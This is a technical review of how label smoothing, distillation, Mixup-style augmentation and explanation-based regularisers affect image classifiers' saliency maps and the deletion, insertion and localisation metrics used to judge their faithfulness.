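With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, label smoothing sets a target of 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. A network matches these targets when the correct logit is $\ln(0.91/0.01) \approx 4.5$ above the rest. A larger gap raises the loss, whereas with ordinary labels it would keep lowering it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the best gap is only 2.4.

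Label smoothing therefore changes confidence by design. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, trained an ImageNet classifier with and without it. Accuracy was 80.9% both times, but the calibration error, which measures how far confidence differs from accuracy, fell from 0.071 to 0.035 with smoothing. Unlike raising the temperature, smoothing also made the training pictures of each class bunch tightly together in the layer before the output, at equal distances from all the other classes. The network lost information about which classes a particular picture resembles.

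Distillation trains a student network to match the outputs of a teacher network. Han, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability*, use the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p, y) + \alpha T^2\,\mathrm{CE}(p^T, q^T),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, $p$ and $q$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and the superscript means that the logits were divided by the temperature $T$. Unlike label smoothing, a teacher spreads the remaining probability unevenly. For a picture of a Border Collie, it gives more to other breeds of dog than to seatbelts.

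Mixup blends two pictures and their labels in the same random proportion $\lambda$:

$$x = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)x_b, \qquad y = \lambda y_a + (1-\lambda)y_b.$$

CutMix uses the same formula for the label, with $\lambda$ as the share of the first picture that the pasted rectangle leaves visible.

*On Mixup Regularization* (2020) points out that Mixup pulls every label towards the average label, so it includes a form of label smoothing and makes predictions less certain. *On Mixup Training* (2019) likewise attributes Mixup's better calibration to the soft labels. *CutMix* (2019), which introduced the method of that name, reports that Mixup makes overconfidence worse and CutMix reduces it. It judged this by whether the network's confidence could separate unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones, so both findings may be right. The difference matters for deletion metrics because they use the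 network's confidence on both intact and damaged pictures.

### Hidden patches and reliance

*CutMix* tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with a blank hole in the middle, and on pictures blank everywhere except the middle. Training with CutMix made the network much more tolerant of both, while Mixup helped only slightly. CutMix did almost as well as Cutout, which blanks out a square in the training pictures, even though CutMix's training pictures had no blanked-out areas.

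The evidence about what networks rely on is weaker. According to the *CutMix* paper, CutMix teaches a network to use more of the object, while Mixup makes it concentrate on small regions. *FMix* (2020) used Grad-CAM to estimate how many of a network's early features contribute to its decisions. The score was 146 without either method, 162 with Mixup and 131 with CutMix. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and both infer reliance partly from saliency maps, which assumes that the maps are faithful.

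| Method | Confidence | Reliance | Occlusion robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Lower | May change as similarities between classes are lost | No direct reason to change |
| Distillation | Depends on the teacher and temperature | May move towards the teacher's | May move towards the teacher's |
| Mixup | Usually lower on ordinary pictures | Probably changes, but the direction is disputed | Slightly higher |
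| CutMix | Usually lower | Probably spreads over more of the object | Much higher |

### Why deletion can favour a tolerant network

Won, Bae and Kim (*Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks*, 2023) compared ordinary training with five ways of mixing images. They tested Mixup; CutMix; SaliencyMix, which pastes in a visually prominent region; RecursiveMix, which reuses mixed images from the previous training step; and PixMix, which blends an image with patterns such as fractals and keeps its original label. They used a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. All five methods raised accuracy on both datasets. Accuracy rose from 92.5% to between 92.9% and 94.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 76.3% to between 77.4% and 79.2% on ImageNet.

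Their deletion test removes the least important parts first, an order known as LeRF. If the map is good, the probability should stay high for as long as possible, so a larger area under the curve is better. They chose this order because the region whose removal lowers the output fastest isn't necessarily an important one.

The area also grows if the network tolerates missing parts. The earlier cat model and its more tolerant version, which has a constant of +1 instead of −2, have the same correct map. Removing the parts from least to most important gives an area of 0.70 for the original and 0.93 for the tolerant version, although the second map is no more faithful. If we remove the most important parts first, tolerance worsens the score instead.

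### Inter-Model Deletion

Won and colleagues measure occlusion robustness separately and subtract it. Their metric, Inter-Model Deletion, works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into small squares, 7 by 7 pixels for ImageNet and 2 by 2 for CIFAR-10, and average the map's scores within each square.
2. Replace the squares with a constant colour one at a time, starting with the lowest average, and record the probability of the class after each step.
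3. Start again with the intact picture and replace the squares in random order. Do this for five random orders and average the results.
4. Subtract the random curve from the map's curve and take the area under the difference.

In symbols, the score is

$$\int \big[f(x^{i}_{\mathrm{LeRF}}) - f(x^{i}_{\mathrm{RaO}})\big]\,dL,$$

where $f$ is the class probability, the two $x^i$ are the pictures after $i$ replacements in the map's order and in random order (RaO), and $L$ is the deletion step. These are the ImageNet results in percentage points, averaged over five kinds of map:

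| Training | Accuracy | Least important first | Random order | Inter-Model Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 68.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 |
| Mixup | 77.4% | 68.5 | 18.7 | 49.8 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 65.4 | 19.2 | 46.2 |
| SaliencyMix | 78.7% | 66.3 | 20.5 | 45.8 |
| RecursiveMix | 79.2% | 73.8 | 21.2 | 52.6 |
| PixMix | 77.4% | 76.1 | 27.2 | 48.9 |

(The paper prints 63.14 where this table has 68.1. The five scores behind that average give 68.14, which also fits the final column.)

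PixMix has by far the best scores for both ordinary and random deletion, but it drops to fourth place when one score is subtracted from the other. RecursiveMix then leads ordinary training by 0.5, which isn't statistically significant, and the other four score lower.

The results differ a lot between kinds of saliency map. One of these, IBA, adds noise inside the network and scores regions by how much information from them is needed for the prediction.

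| Training | Grad-CAM | IBA | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop | CIFAR-10 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.6 | 58.8 | 53.4 | 44.4 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| Mixup | 56.1 | 58.3 | 54.5 | 40.6 | 39.3 | 12.2 |
| CutMix | 49.2 | 51.9 | 48.4 | 41.5 | 39.8 | 15.7 |
| SaliencyMix | 47.3 | 51.5 | 49.4 | 43.0 | 37.9 | 18.0 |
| RecursiveMix | 55.7 | 58.1 | 55.2 | 46.3 | 47.8 | 19.5 |
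| PixMix | 52.2 | 52.2 | 50.6 | 42.4 | 46.9 | 24.3 |

On ImageNet, much of Mixup's lower average came from Guided Backprop. With Guided Backprop excluded, Mixup trailed ordinary training by only 1.1 points, while CutMix still trailed by 5.8. On CIFAR-10, every mixing method scored lower than ordinary training, and Mixup scored less than half as high.

The standard errors are small, at most 0.5 points, but they measure variation between images. For ImageNet, the researchers used networks released by each mixing method's inventors, so the errors don't cover chance differences between training runs or other differences in how the inventors trained them.

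The result was similar but smaller for a vision transformer. Fine-tuning it with TokenMixup, which mixes parts of images inside the transformer, raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.3–82.4% and lowered the average score from 34.3 to 31.2–33.5. Most of the drop came from Grad-CAM, whose score fell from 33.7 to 24.2 with the strongest version, while SmoothGrad's stayed at about 44.

### Mixing labels without mixing pictures

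Won and colleagues tested two versions of Mixup to find out whether its effect came from blending the images or the labels. One version blends the images but uses only the label of the image with the larger share. The other blends the labels but uses only the image with the larger share.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5 | 52.1 |
| Only pictures mixed | 19.0 | 51.1 |
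| Only labels mixed | 13.4 | 45.7 |
| Both mixed (Mixup) | 12.2 | 49.8 |

On CIFAR-10, mixing the labels lowered the score by 14.1 points when the images were intact and by 6.8 when they were already mixed. On ImageNet, the corresponding drops were 6.5 and 1.4 points. Mixing the images lowered the CIFAR-10 score by less: 8.6 points when the labels were intact and 1.3 when they were already mixed. On ImageNet, mixing the images lowered the score by only 1.0 point when the labels were intact, and raised it by 4.1 when they were already mixed.

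The researchers then tried plain label smoothing, and scores fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose. They conclude that soft labels weaken the match between map and model. But soft labels also narrow the range of probabilities. A network that meets its targets exactly gives a class $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ when it is present and $\alpha/K$ when another class is, so the range shrinks from 1 to $1-\alpha$. If both deletion curves shrank in proportion, the score would fall by the same factor, with no change in the maps. We can compare that rough prediction with the measured scores:

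| $\alpha$ | CIFAR-10, measured | CIFAR-10, predicted | ImageNet, measured | ImageNet, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5 | – | 52.1 | – |
| 0.1 | 22.4 | 24.8 | 49.6 | 46.9 |
| 0.3 | 17.3 | 19.3 | 43.9 | 36.5 |
| 0.5 | 11.6 | 13.8 | 39.5 | 26.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the narrower range could explain most of the fall in scores. On ImageNet, scores fell less than expected from the narrower range. The average scores are therefore weak evidence that label smoothing makes saliency maps less faithful.

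Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10 is an exception. Its score fell from 27.9 to 16.9, 6.8 and finally 0.1, which is no better than a random order. A narrower range can shrink a map's lead over random deletion, but it can't eliminate it. SmoothGrad still scored 18.4 on the same network, so the choice of which squares to delete still affected the network's output. Comparing two maps of one network avoids the differences in confidence and tolerance between networks, so this is the best evidence in the study that soft labels can make a map less faithful.

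Saturation may be the reason. Once the gap between the logits reaches the size set by the soft labels, more evidence for the class shouldn't widen it, so the gradient at an unaltered image may reveal little about which parts of the image matter. Grad-CAM uses the gradient only at the image itself, whereas SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies. This explanation fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet, where Grad-CAM kept 79% of its score at $\alpha = 0.5$ and Guided Backprop kept only 60%.

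The version of Mixup with mixed labels and intact pictures also hints at how noisy these results are. On CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so the visible picture's share of the label averaged 0.75. The other class in the label can't be predicted from the picture, so the network's best prediction is the average label, which is 0.775 for the visible class and 0.025 for each other class. These are exactly the targets of label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.25$. We'd expect a score between the 22.4 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and the 17.3 for $\alpha = 0.3$, but it was 13.4. Either the randomness of the labels itself affects the score, or separate training runs differ by several points.

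Won and colleagues suggest mixing only the pictures, not their labels, when explanations matter, as in medicine. This would probably reduce accuracy somewhat. *CutMix* reports that mixing both lowered the error rate on CIFAR-100 from 16.45% to 14.47%, but giving each mixed picture only the label of its larger part lowered it to just 15.89%.

They also fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 networks to score well on Inter-Model Deletion with Grad-CAM maps. After ten more passes through the training data, the average score over all five maps rose from 12.2 to 18.3 for Mixup and from 15.7 to 19.1 for CutMix. Both scores were still well below the 27.5 for ordinary training.

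### Does the subtraction remove the confounding?

Won and colleagues support their metric with correlations across the six ways of training. On ImageNet, the correlation with random deletion scores was 0.869 for ordinary deletion and −0.192 for Inter-Model Deletion. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.512 and −0.020. The value of 0.869 comes from the misprinted average of 63.14, and with 68.14 it falls to 0.75. Inter-Model Deletion still has the weaker correlation, but six networks are too few to show that a correlation is zero.

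Even a correlation of zero wouldn't show that the comparison is fair, because subtraction can correct too much. Here are the cat models again, each with a perfect map:

| Model | Least important first | Random order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.696 | 0.522 | 0.17 |
| More tolerant | 0.927 | 0.894 | 0.03 |
| Original with halved logits | 0.647 | 0.521 | 0.13 |

The tolerant model looked better than the original before the subtraction, but now it looks much worse. Its random curve is so high that even a perfect map can't score much above it. *Kinematic Causal Attribution* (2026) describes an extreme case in models that classify moving clouds of 3D points. Deleting points at random hardly affects these models, and a random ranking has an insertion area of 0.920, so no map can beat it by more than 0.08. CutMix and PixMix made the networks more tolerant, so this limit may explain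 some of their lower scores.

The third model differs from the original only in confidence, yet its score is more than a quarter lower, so soft labels can lower the score by changing confidence alone.

Random deletion also leaves small square gaps scattered across the picture, whereas deletion guided by a smooth map such as Grad-CAM's removes whole connected regions, starting with the background. CutMix trains networks on pictures with one large rectangle replaced, so it may help them more with connected gaps than with scattered ones. A better control might use a map from a different picture, which would be just as smooth but mark the wrong places.

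Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) tried a different correction in *EvalAttAI*. They normalised each network's deletion and insertion curves with its own random curve, but concluded that the two metrics contradict each other. They proposed a test that shifts every pixel slightly, in proportion to its score on the map, instead of hiding pixels. Plain gradients did best, which isn't surprising because a small shift along the gradient changes the output faster than any other shift of the same size.

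Another option is to compare saliency maps only between predictions of similar confidence. Using one fixed pedestrian detector, Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, found correlations of 0.70 to 0.82 between the area under the deletion curve and the strength of a detection before deletion. A smaller area counts as better, so the weakest detections seemed to have the most faithful maps. Florez-Zela therefore compared two driving datasets only within groups of detections of similar strength. Two differently trained networks could likewise be compared on images where they are equally confident, though this wouldn't correct for differences in how well they tolerate deleted regions.

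The rank correlation that Hesse and colleagues use doesn't depend on temperature, but none of these studies applied it to networks trained with Mixup or CutMix. It is therefore unclear how much of the measured decline comes from the maps.

### Localisation scores

Papers that introduce mixing methods often report better localisation as a benefit. In the usual test, researchers keep the part of a saliency map above a threshold, draw a box around it and compare this with a box drawn by a person. *CutMix* reports that localisation accuracy on this test rose from 49.4% to 54.8% for a ResNet-50 on a dataset of bird images.

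Won and colleagues object that this test ignores the scores inside the outline. If two maps have the same outline, they get the same result even if one has its highest scores on the object and the other has them just beside it. They instead used EnergyPG, which measures the share of a map's total score that falls inside the box a person drew around the object. On 2,000 ImageNet pictures, the average was 0.559 for ordinary training, 0.489 for Mixup and 0.500 for CutMix. The mixing methods spread the maps more widely, adding some score on the object and more around it.

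Again, Guided Backprop accounts for much of the difference. Its EnergyPG fell from 0.651 to 0.403 with Mixup, and excluding Guided Backprop, the averages would be 0.536, 0.511 and 0.504. These scores measure only localisation. If a CutMix network uses more of the background, a faithful map should show that and will score lower.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing faithfulness. They trained networks to name the scene in images from Yang and Kim (2019), who had pasted random objects into random scenes, such as a dog into a bamboo forest. The object does not help identify the scene, so a network that is right 94% of the time must rely mostly on the background. Yet with Mixup, the Grad-CAM maps concentrated on the object, even for correct predictions. This suggests that the maps were unfaithful, but the researchers showed only example pictures.

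### Units that match human concepts

Han and colleagues compared label smoothing with distillation using network dissection, a method that examines a network's internal units. For each unit in the last convolutional layer, they marked the areas where its activation was in the top 0.5%. If these areas overlapped sufficiently with regions that people had labelled as, say, "dog" or "grass", they counted the unit as a concept detector. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet three times with each method and averaged the results:

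| Training | Accuracy | Concept detectors | Of these, for objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.9% | 275 | 146 |
| Label smoothing | 70.1% | 219 | 107 |
| Distillation from a ResNet-34 | 70.8% | 312 | 155 |
| Distillation from another ResNet-18 | 70.6% | 316 | 173 |

Label smoothing barely changed accuracy but reduced the count by a fifth. Distillation raised both. The researchers think this is because a teacher's outputs show which classes are alike, so the student learns what dogs have in common. For an image of a dog, label smoothing instead gives "valley" the same target probability as another breed. A finding by Müller and colleagues supports part of this account. A teacher trained on handwritten digits with label smoothing made fewer errors than one trained with dropout (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more (0.91% against 0.74%).

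However, the number of detectors doesn't change steadily as label smoothing increases. With $\alpha = 0.5$ instead of 0.1, it rose again to 255, while accuracy fell to 68.0%.

The number of units that match human concepts does not measure faithfulness, because counting them involves no saliency map and doesn't test what the prediction depends on. A network can have few such units and still have a saliency map that ranks its input features correctly.

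Han and colleagues also ran DiffROAR, which comes closer because it tests whether new networks learn more from a map's top-ranked pixels than from its bottom-ranked ones. They averaged the score over nine shares of pixels and ten random starts:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.39 | 4.39 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 18.36 | 22.32 |

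Distillation did better on all three, but the gain on CIFAR-100 is tiny and the researchers give no spread for any of the averages. The gains could also come from a change in reliance rather than more faithful maps. The researchers didn't run DiffROAR on networks trained with label smoothing, so their DiffROAR results can't confirm that the drop in concept detectors came with worse maps.

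## Training a model to produce better explanations

Dropout, label smoothing and the other methods so far change saliency maps only as a side effect. Researchers can also put the maps into the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{exp}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is low when the maps have some desired property, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{exp}}$. The method that computes the maps stays the same, so training can improve them only by changing the model. A better-looking map may mean that the model relies on different features, or only that it makes the same predictions with a different map.

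### Consistency under image transformations

If someone flips a photograph of a dog, the heatmap should flip with it, but Grad-CAM maps often don't behave this way. Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, introduced a loss called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC) to correct this. It applies a random transformation $T_i$, such as cropping or flipping, to each picture $x_i$ in a batch. It then compares the transformed map of the original picture with the map of the transformed picture:

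$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $g$ is the Grad-CAM map, sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is low when a map matches its own transformed version better than it matches the maps of other pictures. The comparison with other pictures is essential because a map spread evenly over every image would otherwise be perfectly consistent. Without it, the share of the heatmap inside the box around the object was 39.8%, compared with 54.8% for ordinary training and 71.8% for the full loss.

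On ImageNet, CGC lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 74.6% and raised its insertion score from 0.486 to 0.522. The paper doesn't report deletion scores. On smaller datasets of similar-looking classes, CGC behaved more like an ordinary regulariser and raised accuracy, for example from 83.7% to 85.7% on types of aircraft.

When the ImageNet networks were explained with a different method, contrastive top-down attention, CGC raised the share of the heatmap inside the box only from 74.8% to 75.5%. If the network had come to rely much more on the object, we'd expect this share to rise more, though it had less room to improve than the Grad-CAM share. CGC may have changed the Grad-CAM maps more than it changed what the network uses.

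### CGC on brain scans

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) tested CGC on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Each slice shows one of three kinds of brain tumour, which radiologists had outlined. The researchers divided the patients into five groups and trained a ResNet-50 five times with CGC and five times without, holding out a different group for testing each time. Training didn't use the outlines, and every run had the same random seed.

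They measured localisation with the pointing game, which is the share of slices where the map's highest point lies inside the tumour, and with the share of the whole map inside it. Besides insertion and deletion they used Iterative Removal of Features (IROF), which divides a slice into 70 regions and removes them in the order of their average scores. The table gives means and standard deviations over the five groups:

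| Measure | Ordinary training | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% ± 1.9 | 94.9% ± 1.6 |
| Pointing game | 27.2% ± 3.8 | 36.0% ± 4.0 |
| Share of map inside tumour | 11.2% ± 1.6 | 18.0% ± 2.7 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

Only localisation clearly improved, by more than twice the spread between groups. Insertion and deletion both rose by 0.05, which is an improvement for insertion but not for deletion. A model that is more confident, or less affected by missing pixels, would raise both scores with any saliency map. Insertion minus deletion is 0.37 for both models.

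The meningioma results don't fit a uniform rise. Insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90 and deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41, so deletion must have worsened for the other two tumour types taken together. But the meningioma deletion score with CGC had a standard deviation of 0.23, so this could easily be noise. Scoring a random ranking on each model and reporting each model's average confidence would have helped to separate these explanations.

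The study therefore supports the claim that CGC improved localisation, but it doesn't show whether the maps became more or less faithful. Akter and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. They also acknowledge that they didn't measure consistency under transformations, the property that CGC trains, and that they can't tell from a single seed how much the results vary between training runs.

Improving localisation on this dataset could make the maps less faithful, because the models may be using the tumour's surroundings. Wallis and Buvat had shown that a classifier can predict the tumour type from parts of these slices outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, both models were more than 94% accurate, yet their maps peaked inside the tumour only 7% and 13% of the time. Hiding the tumour in some slices and everything else in others would show which part the predictions depend on.

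### Masking the features with low scores

Saliency-guided training uses the model's own gradient map to decide what the model should ignore. At each training step, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, replace the $k$ features with the lowest gradients and penalise any change in the output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x), y) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

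Here $\tilde x$ is the masked input and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Random values replace the low-ranked features in images and time series, while in texts the preceding high-ranked word replaces each low-ranked one. The method aims to stop the model responding to features that aren't needed for its predictions, so that their gradients shrink towards zero. On CIFAR-10 it increased the time for each pass through the data from 24 seconds to 75.

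The most convincing evidence comes from ten artificial time-series datasets in which the researchers knew which points were informative. They measured how precisely each map found these points and subtracted the score of a random ranking for the same model. For a convolutional network, the training raised this difference from 0.106 to 0.168 with plain gradients and from 0.233 to 0.291 with integrated gradients. The difference also rose for the other four kinds of map, and for all six kinds in a recurrent network with an added attention mechanism. But in a transformer it fell for five of the six, for example from 0.061 to 0.044 with integrated gradients. An ordinary recurrent network scored below random with or without the training.

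On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of gradient maps rose from 0.200 to 0.240, and sufficiency improved from 0.042 to 0.013. The sufficiency gain is partly expected, because the model is trained to keep its output when low-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency measures almost the same thing. Comprehensiveness isn't in the loss, so its improvement is more informative. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, gradient maps changed by only 0.001 on either metric. On a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, sufficiency improved, but random words still scored better than any of the maps.

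Ismail and colleagues doubted removal metrics. They blacked out the pixels each saliency map ranked highest in images of handwritten digits, where black is an ordinary background colour, and accuracy fell faster after saliency-guided training for every kind of map. But the curves for an ordinarily trained model changed when they filled the gaps with the average colour instead, or retrained the model as ROAR does. They therefore didn't run this test on photographs, which have no such neutral replacement.

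### Agreement with human annotations

Another approach is to have people mark the relevant parts of each input and train the model to agree with them. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, did this for models that answer questions about pictures. They added four terms to the usual loss. Here $x_e$ is the picture with only the marked regions $e$ left, $x_u$ is the picture with only the unmarked regions left, and $\hat r$ is the model's saliency map:

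| Term | What it penalises | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Wrong answers from the marked regions alone | $\mathrm{CE}(f(x_e), y)$ |
| Uncertainty | Confident answers without the marked regions | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathrm{uniform}\,\|\,f(x_u))$ |
| Invariance | Map scores on unmarked regions | $\lVert \hat r_u\rVert_1$ |
| Alignment | Low similarity between map and annotation | $1-\cos(\hat r, e)$ |

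Sufficiency and uncertainty train the model on altered pictures and don't involve a map at all. Invariance and alignment act on the map.

On CLEVR-XAI, a collection of computer-generated scenes, the four terms together raised accuracy from 71.4% to 72.8%. On a test set with a different mix of questions, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.8%. Random annotations lowered it to 33.3%, so the human annotations did help. However, Quintin, who reviewed such methods on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, discusses an earlier study in which random annotations helped as much as human ones. Quintin guesses that those methods merely made the model smoother.

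The gains on CLEVR-XAI didn't come from more human-like maps. With all four terms, the most accurate combination, the average rank correlation between map and annotation fell from 0.29 to 0.23. Across models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19.

For individual predictions, plausibility was related to accuracy, but only when the map was also faithful. Ying and colleagues grouped four million predictions by the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of their maps. In the most faithful group, the model was right about 90% of the time when the map closely matched the annotation and about 12.5% of the time when it matched worst. In the least faithful group, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy. This makes sense because a map can reveal that the model used the wrong object only if it shows what the model used. Confidence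 may explain part of the pattern, since it affects both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and confident answers are more often right.

They also tested whether such measures can predict a model's accuracy on the shifted questions. Ordinary test accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on those questions. Adding explanation scores didn't improve the prediction, since the correlation was 0.852 with three measures of whether the model used the marked regions properly and 0.861 with plausibility and faithfulness instead. Average confidence raised the correlation to 0.907, but it didn't help with another type of model.

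### Changing the map without changing the model

A model can satisfy a loss on its saliency map and still rely on the wrong feature. Suppose a classifier recognises horses only by a watermark, with a horse logit of 4(watermark) and a logit of 0 for the other class. People mark the horse in each image, and training penalises gradients of the horse logit outside the marked region. Adding 4(horse) − 4(watermark) to both logits turns the horse logit into 4(horse), so its gradient map lies entirely on the horse. But the difference between the logits is still 4(watermark), so every prediction depends on the watermark as before.

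Penalising the gradient of the loss or the probability closes this loophole, but the penalty then almost vanishes for very confident correct predictions.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested the four VisFIS terms separately on pictures of clothing with planted shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the label, or a tint over the whole picture. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pictures and tested it on others where the shortcut was random. The sufficiency term raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points, and the two terms that act on the map raised it by at most 1.6. The map terms improved plausibility more, raising the share of the map on the clothing by up to 14 points on average. The researchers chose the strength of each term by accuracy on the same test pictures, so the accuracy gains are probably somewhat too high.

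Training used gradient maps, and plausibility improved most clearly for these and related maps. The gains were weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. As with CGC, this suggests that training changed gradient-based maps more than it changed the model.

The sufficiency term worked best when the shortcut was separate from the clothing, because training on the clothing alone removes the shortcut. It was less effective against the tint, which also colours the clothing.

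Faithfulness scores did not track accuracy or plausibility. When the background matched the label 95% of the time, the sufficiency term made the model more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but the scores of all six kinds of map fell. When the shortcut was the coloured square, all four terms together improved accuracy, reliance on the clothing and plausibility, but the faithfulness scores fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues think that training shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the model's reliance. The change in reliance could also explain the drop. A model that depends on one small square is easy to explain, and the original maps may have scored well because they correctly marked the square.

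### Regularising the explanation of a fixed classifier

Changes in confidence and reliance can't confuse the comparison if the regulariser leaves the classifier alone. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, took this approach for explanations made of concepts, recurring patterns such as fur or ears, instead of pixels. They take the activations $A$ just before the output layer for many pictures of one class, and approximate them by a set of concepts $W$ and the amount $U$ of each concept in each picture. No entry of $U$ or $W$ may be negative. FACE minimises

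$$\tfrac12\lVert A-UW^{\top}\rVert^2+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h(A)\,\|\,h(UW^{\top})\big),$$

where $h$ gives the class probabilities from the activations. Earlier methods used only the first term, the reconstruction error. A small error can still change the prediction if it falls in a direction to which the output layer is sensitive. With CRAFT, one of these earlier methods, a ResNet-34 still recognised only 40% of the train pictures that it had originally classified correctly. With FACE, it recognised all of them.

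On ImageNet, FACE raised the concept insertion score from CRAFT's 0.932 to 0.969 and the deletion score from 0.752 to 0.891. Higher is better for both, because this version of deletion measures the area above the accuracy curve. A small weight on the new term, such as $\lambda=10^{-5}$, was enough to improve faithfulness. With weights of 1,000 or more, faithfulness dropped sharply on ImageNet and on COCO, another image dataset. On ImageNet, these weights also reduced the classifier's accuracy on the reconstructed activations, though the classifier itself never changes.

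The insertion gain is partly due to the training objective, because once all the concepts are restored, the test measures accuracy on the full reconstruction, which the new term trains directly. This can't explain the deletion gain, because starting from a lower accuracy would leave more area above the curve and so improve CRAFT's score. But FACE also concentrates importance in fewer concepts, so removing its top concept may erase more of the activations. With that reservation, the results are good evidence that a regulariser can improve an explanation.

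### When the loss resembles the metric

Training on the metric isn't always a problem. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, fit a linear function to the model's outputs at $m$ points $x'_j$ near each training example and penalise the error of the fit:

$$R = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x'_j)-\beta_x\cdot x'_j\big)^2$$

Here $\beta_x$ holds the weights of the linear function. LIME explains predictions with the same kind of fit, and its error fell by at least 25% on seven regression datasets and a medical one, while the model's predictions improved slightly. The loss is nearly identical to the metric, but the model did become closer to linear around each example, so a linear explanation describes it better. Explanations from a method that chooses its nearby points differently also improved. The other regulariser, for stability,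 only requires the output to change little near each example, so a model that gives the same output for every input would satisfy it perfectly.

Insertion and deletion are riskier targets, because a model can improve its scores by changing how it responds to missing pixels. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2023), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, fine-tune a classifier on both scores:

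$$\Omega_{\mathrm{Ins}} = -\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log P_c\big(x^{(s)}_{\mathrm{ins}}\big),\qquad \Omega_{\mathrm{Del}} = \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log\frac{P_c\big(x^{(s)}_{\mathrm{del}}\big)}{P_c(x)}$$

Replacing the sharp cut-off between kept and removed pixels with a smooth one gives the losses useful gradients. On CIFAR-10 with Grad-CAM, training with these losses improved both scores for 57.8% of 1,000 test images, compared with 34.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy could be kept about the same.

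A model can lower these losses by relying more clearly on the pixels that the map marks. It can also learn to make confident predictions when the top-ranked patches are visible among filler and uncertain ones when they are missing, regardless of how it processes whole pictures. Hsia and colleagues designed a detector to do this for texts. With LIME on BoolQ, it raised the sum of comprehensiveness and sufficiency to 1.00, the highest possible value.

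Yoshikawa and Iwata argue that their comparison is, if anything, unfair to their own models, because missing pixels disrupt ordinary models more easily, which can raise those models' scores. This is true of the deletion metric, but on insertion, tolerance of missing pixels raises scores. Their better evidence comes from a metric that isn't part of the training losses. It measures the correlation between the scores of randomly chosen patches and the drop in confidence when those patches are masked, and it improved on both of their image datasets. This metric still relies on masked images, so it can't rule out that the models had learned a special response to masking.

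Quintin favours training models to fit their saliency method, and proposes a way to test how easily such training could make the maps misleading. People would mark every feature that could solve a task, and training would then penalise the model whenever its map highlighted any of them. The model could stay accurate only by using features that the map fails to show, so the more accurate it remains, the less the method can be trusted. A gradient map of a logit would fail completely, because adding the same input-dependent shift to every logit could cancel the gradient without changing the model's predictions.
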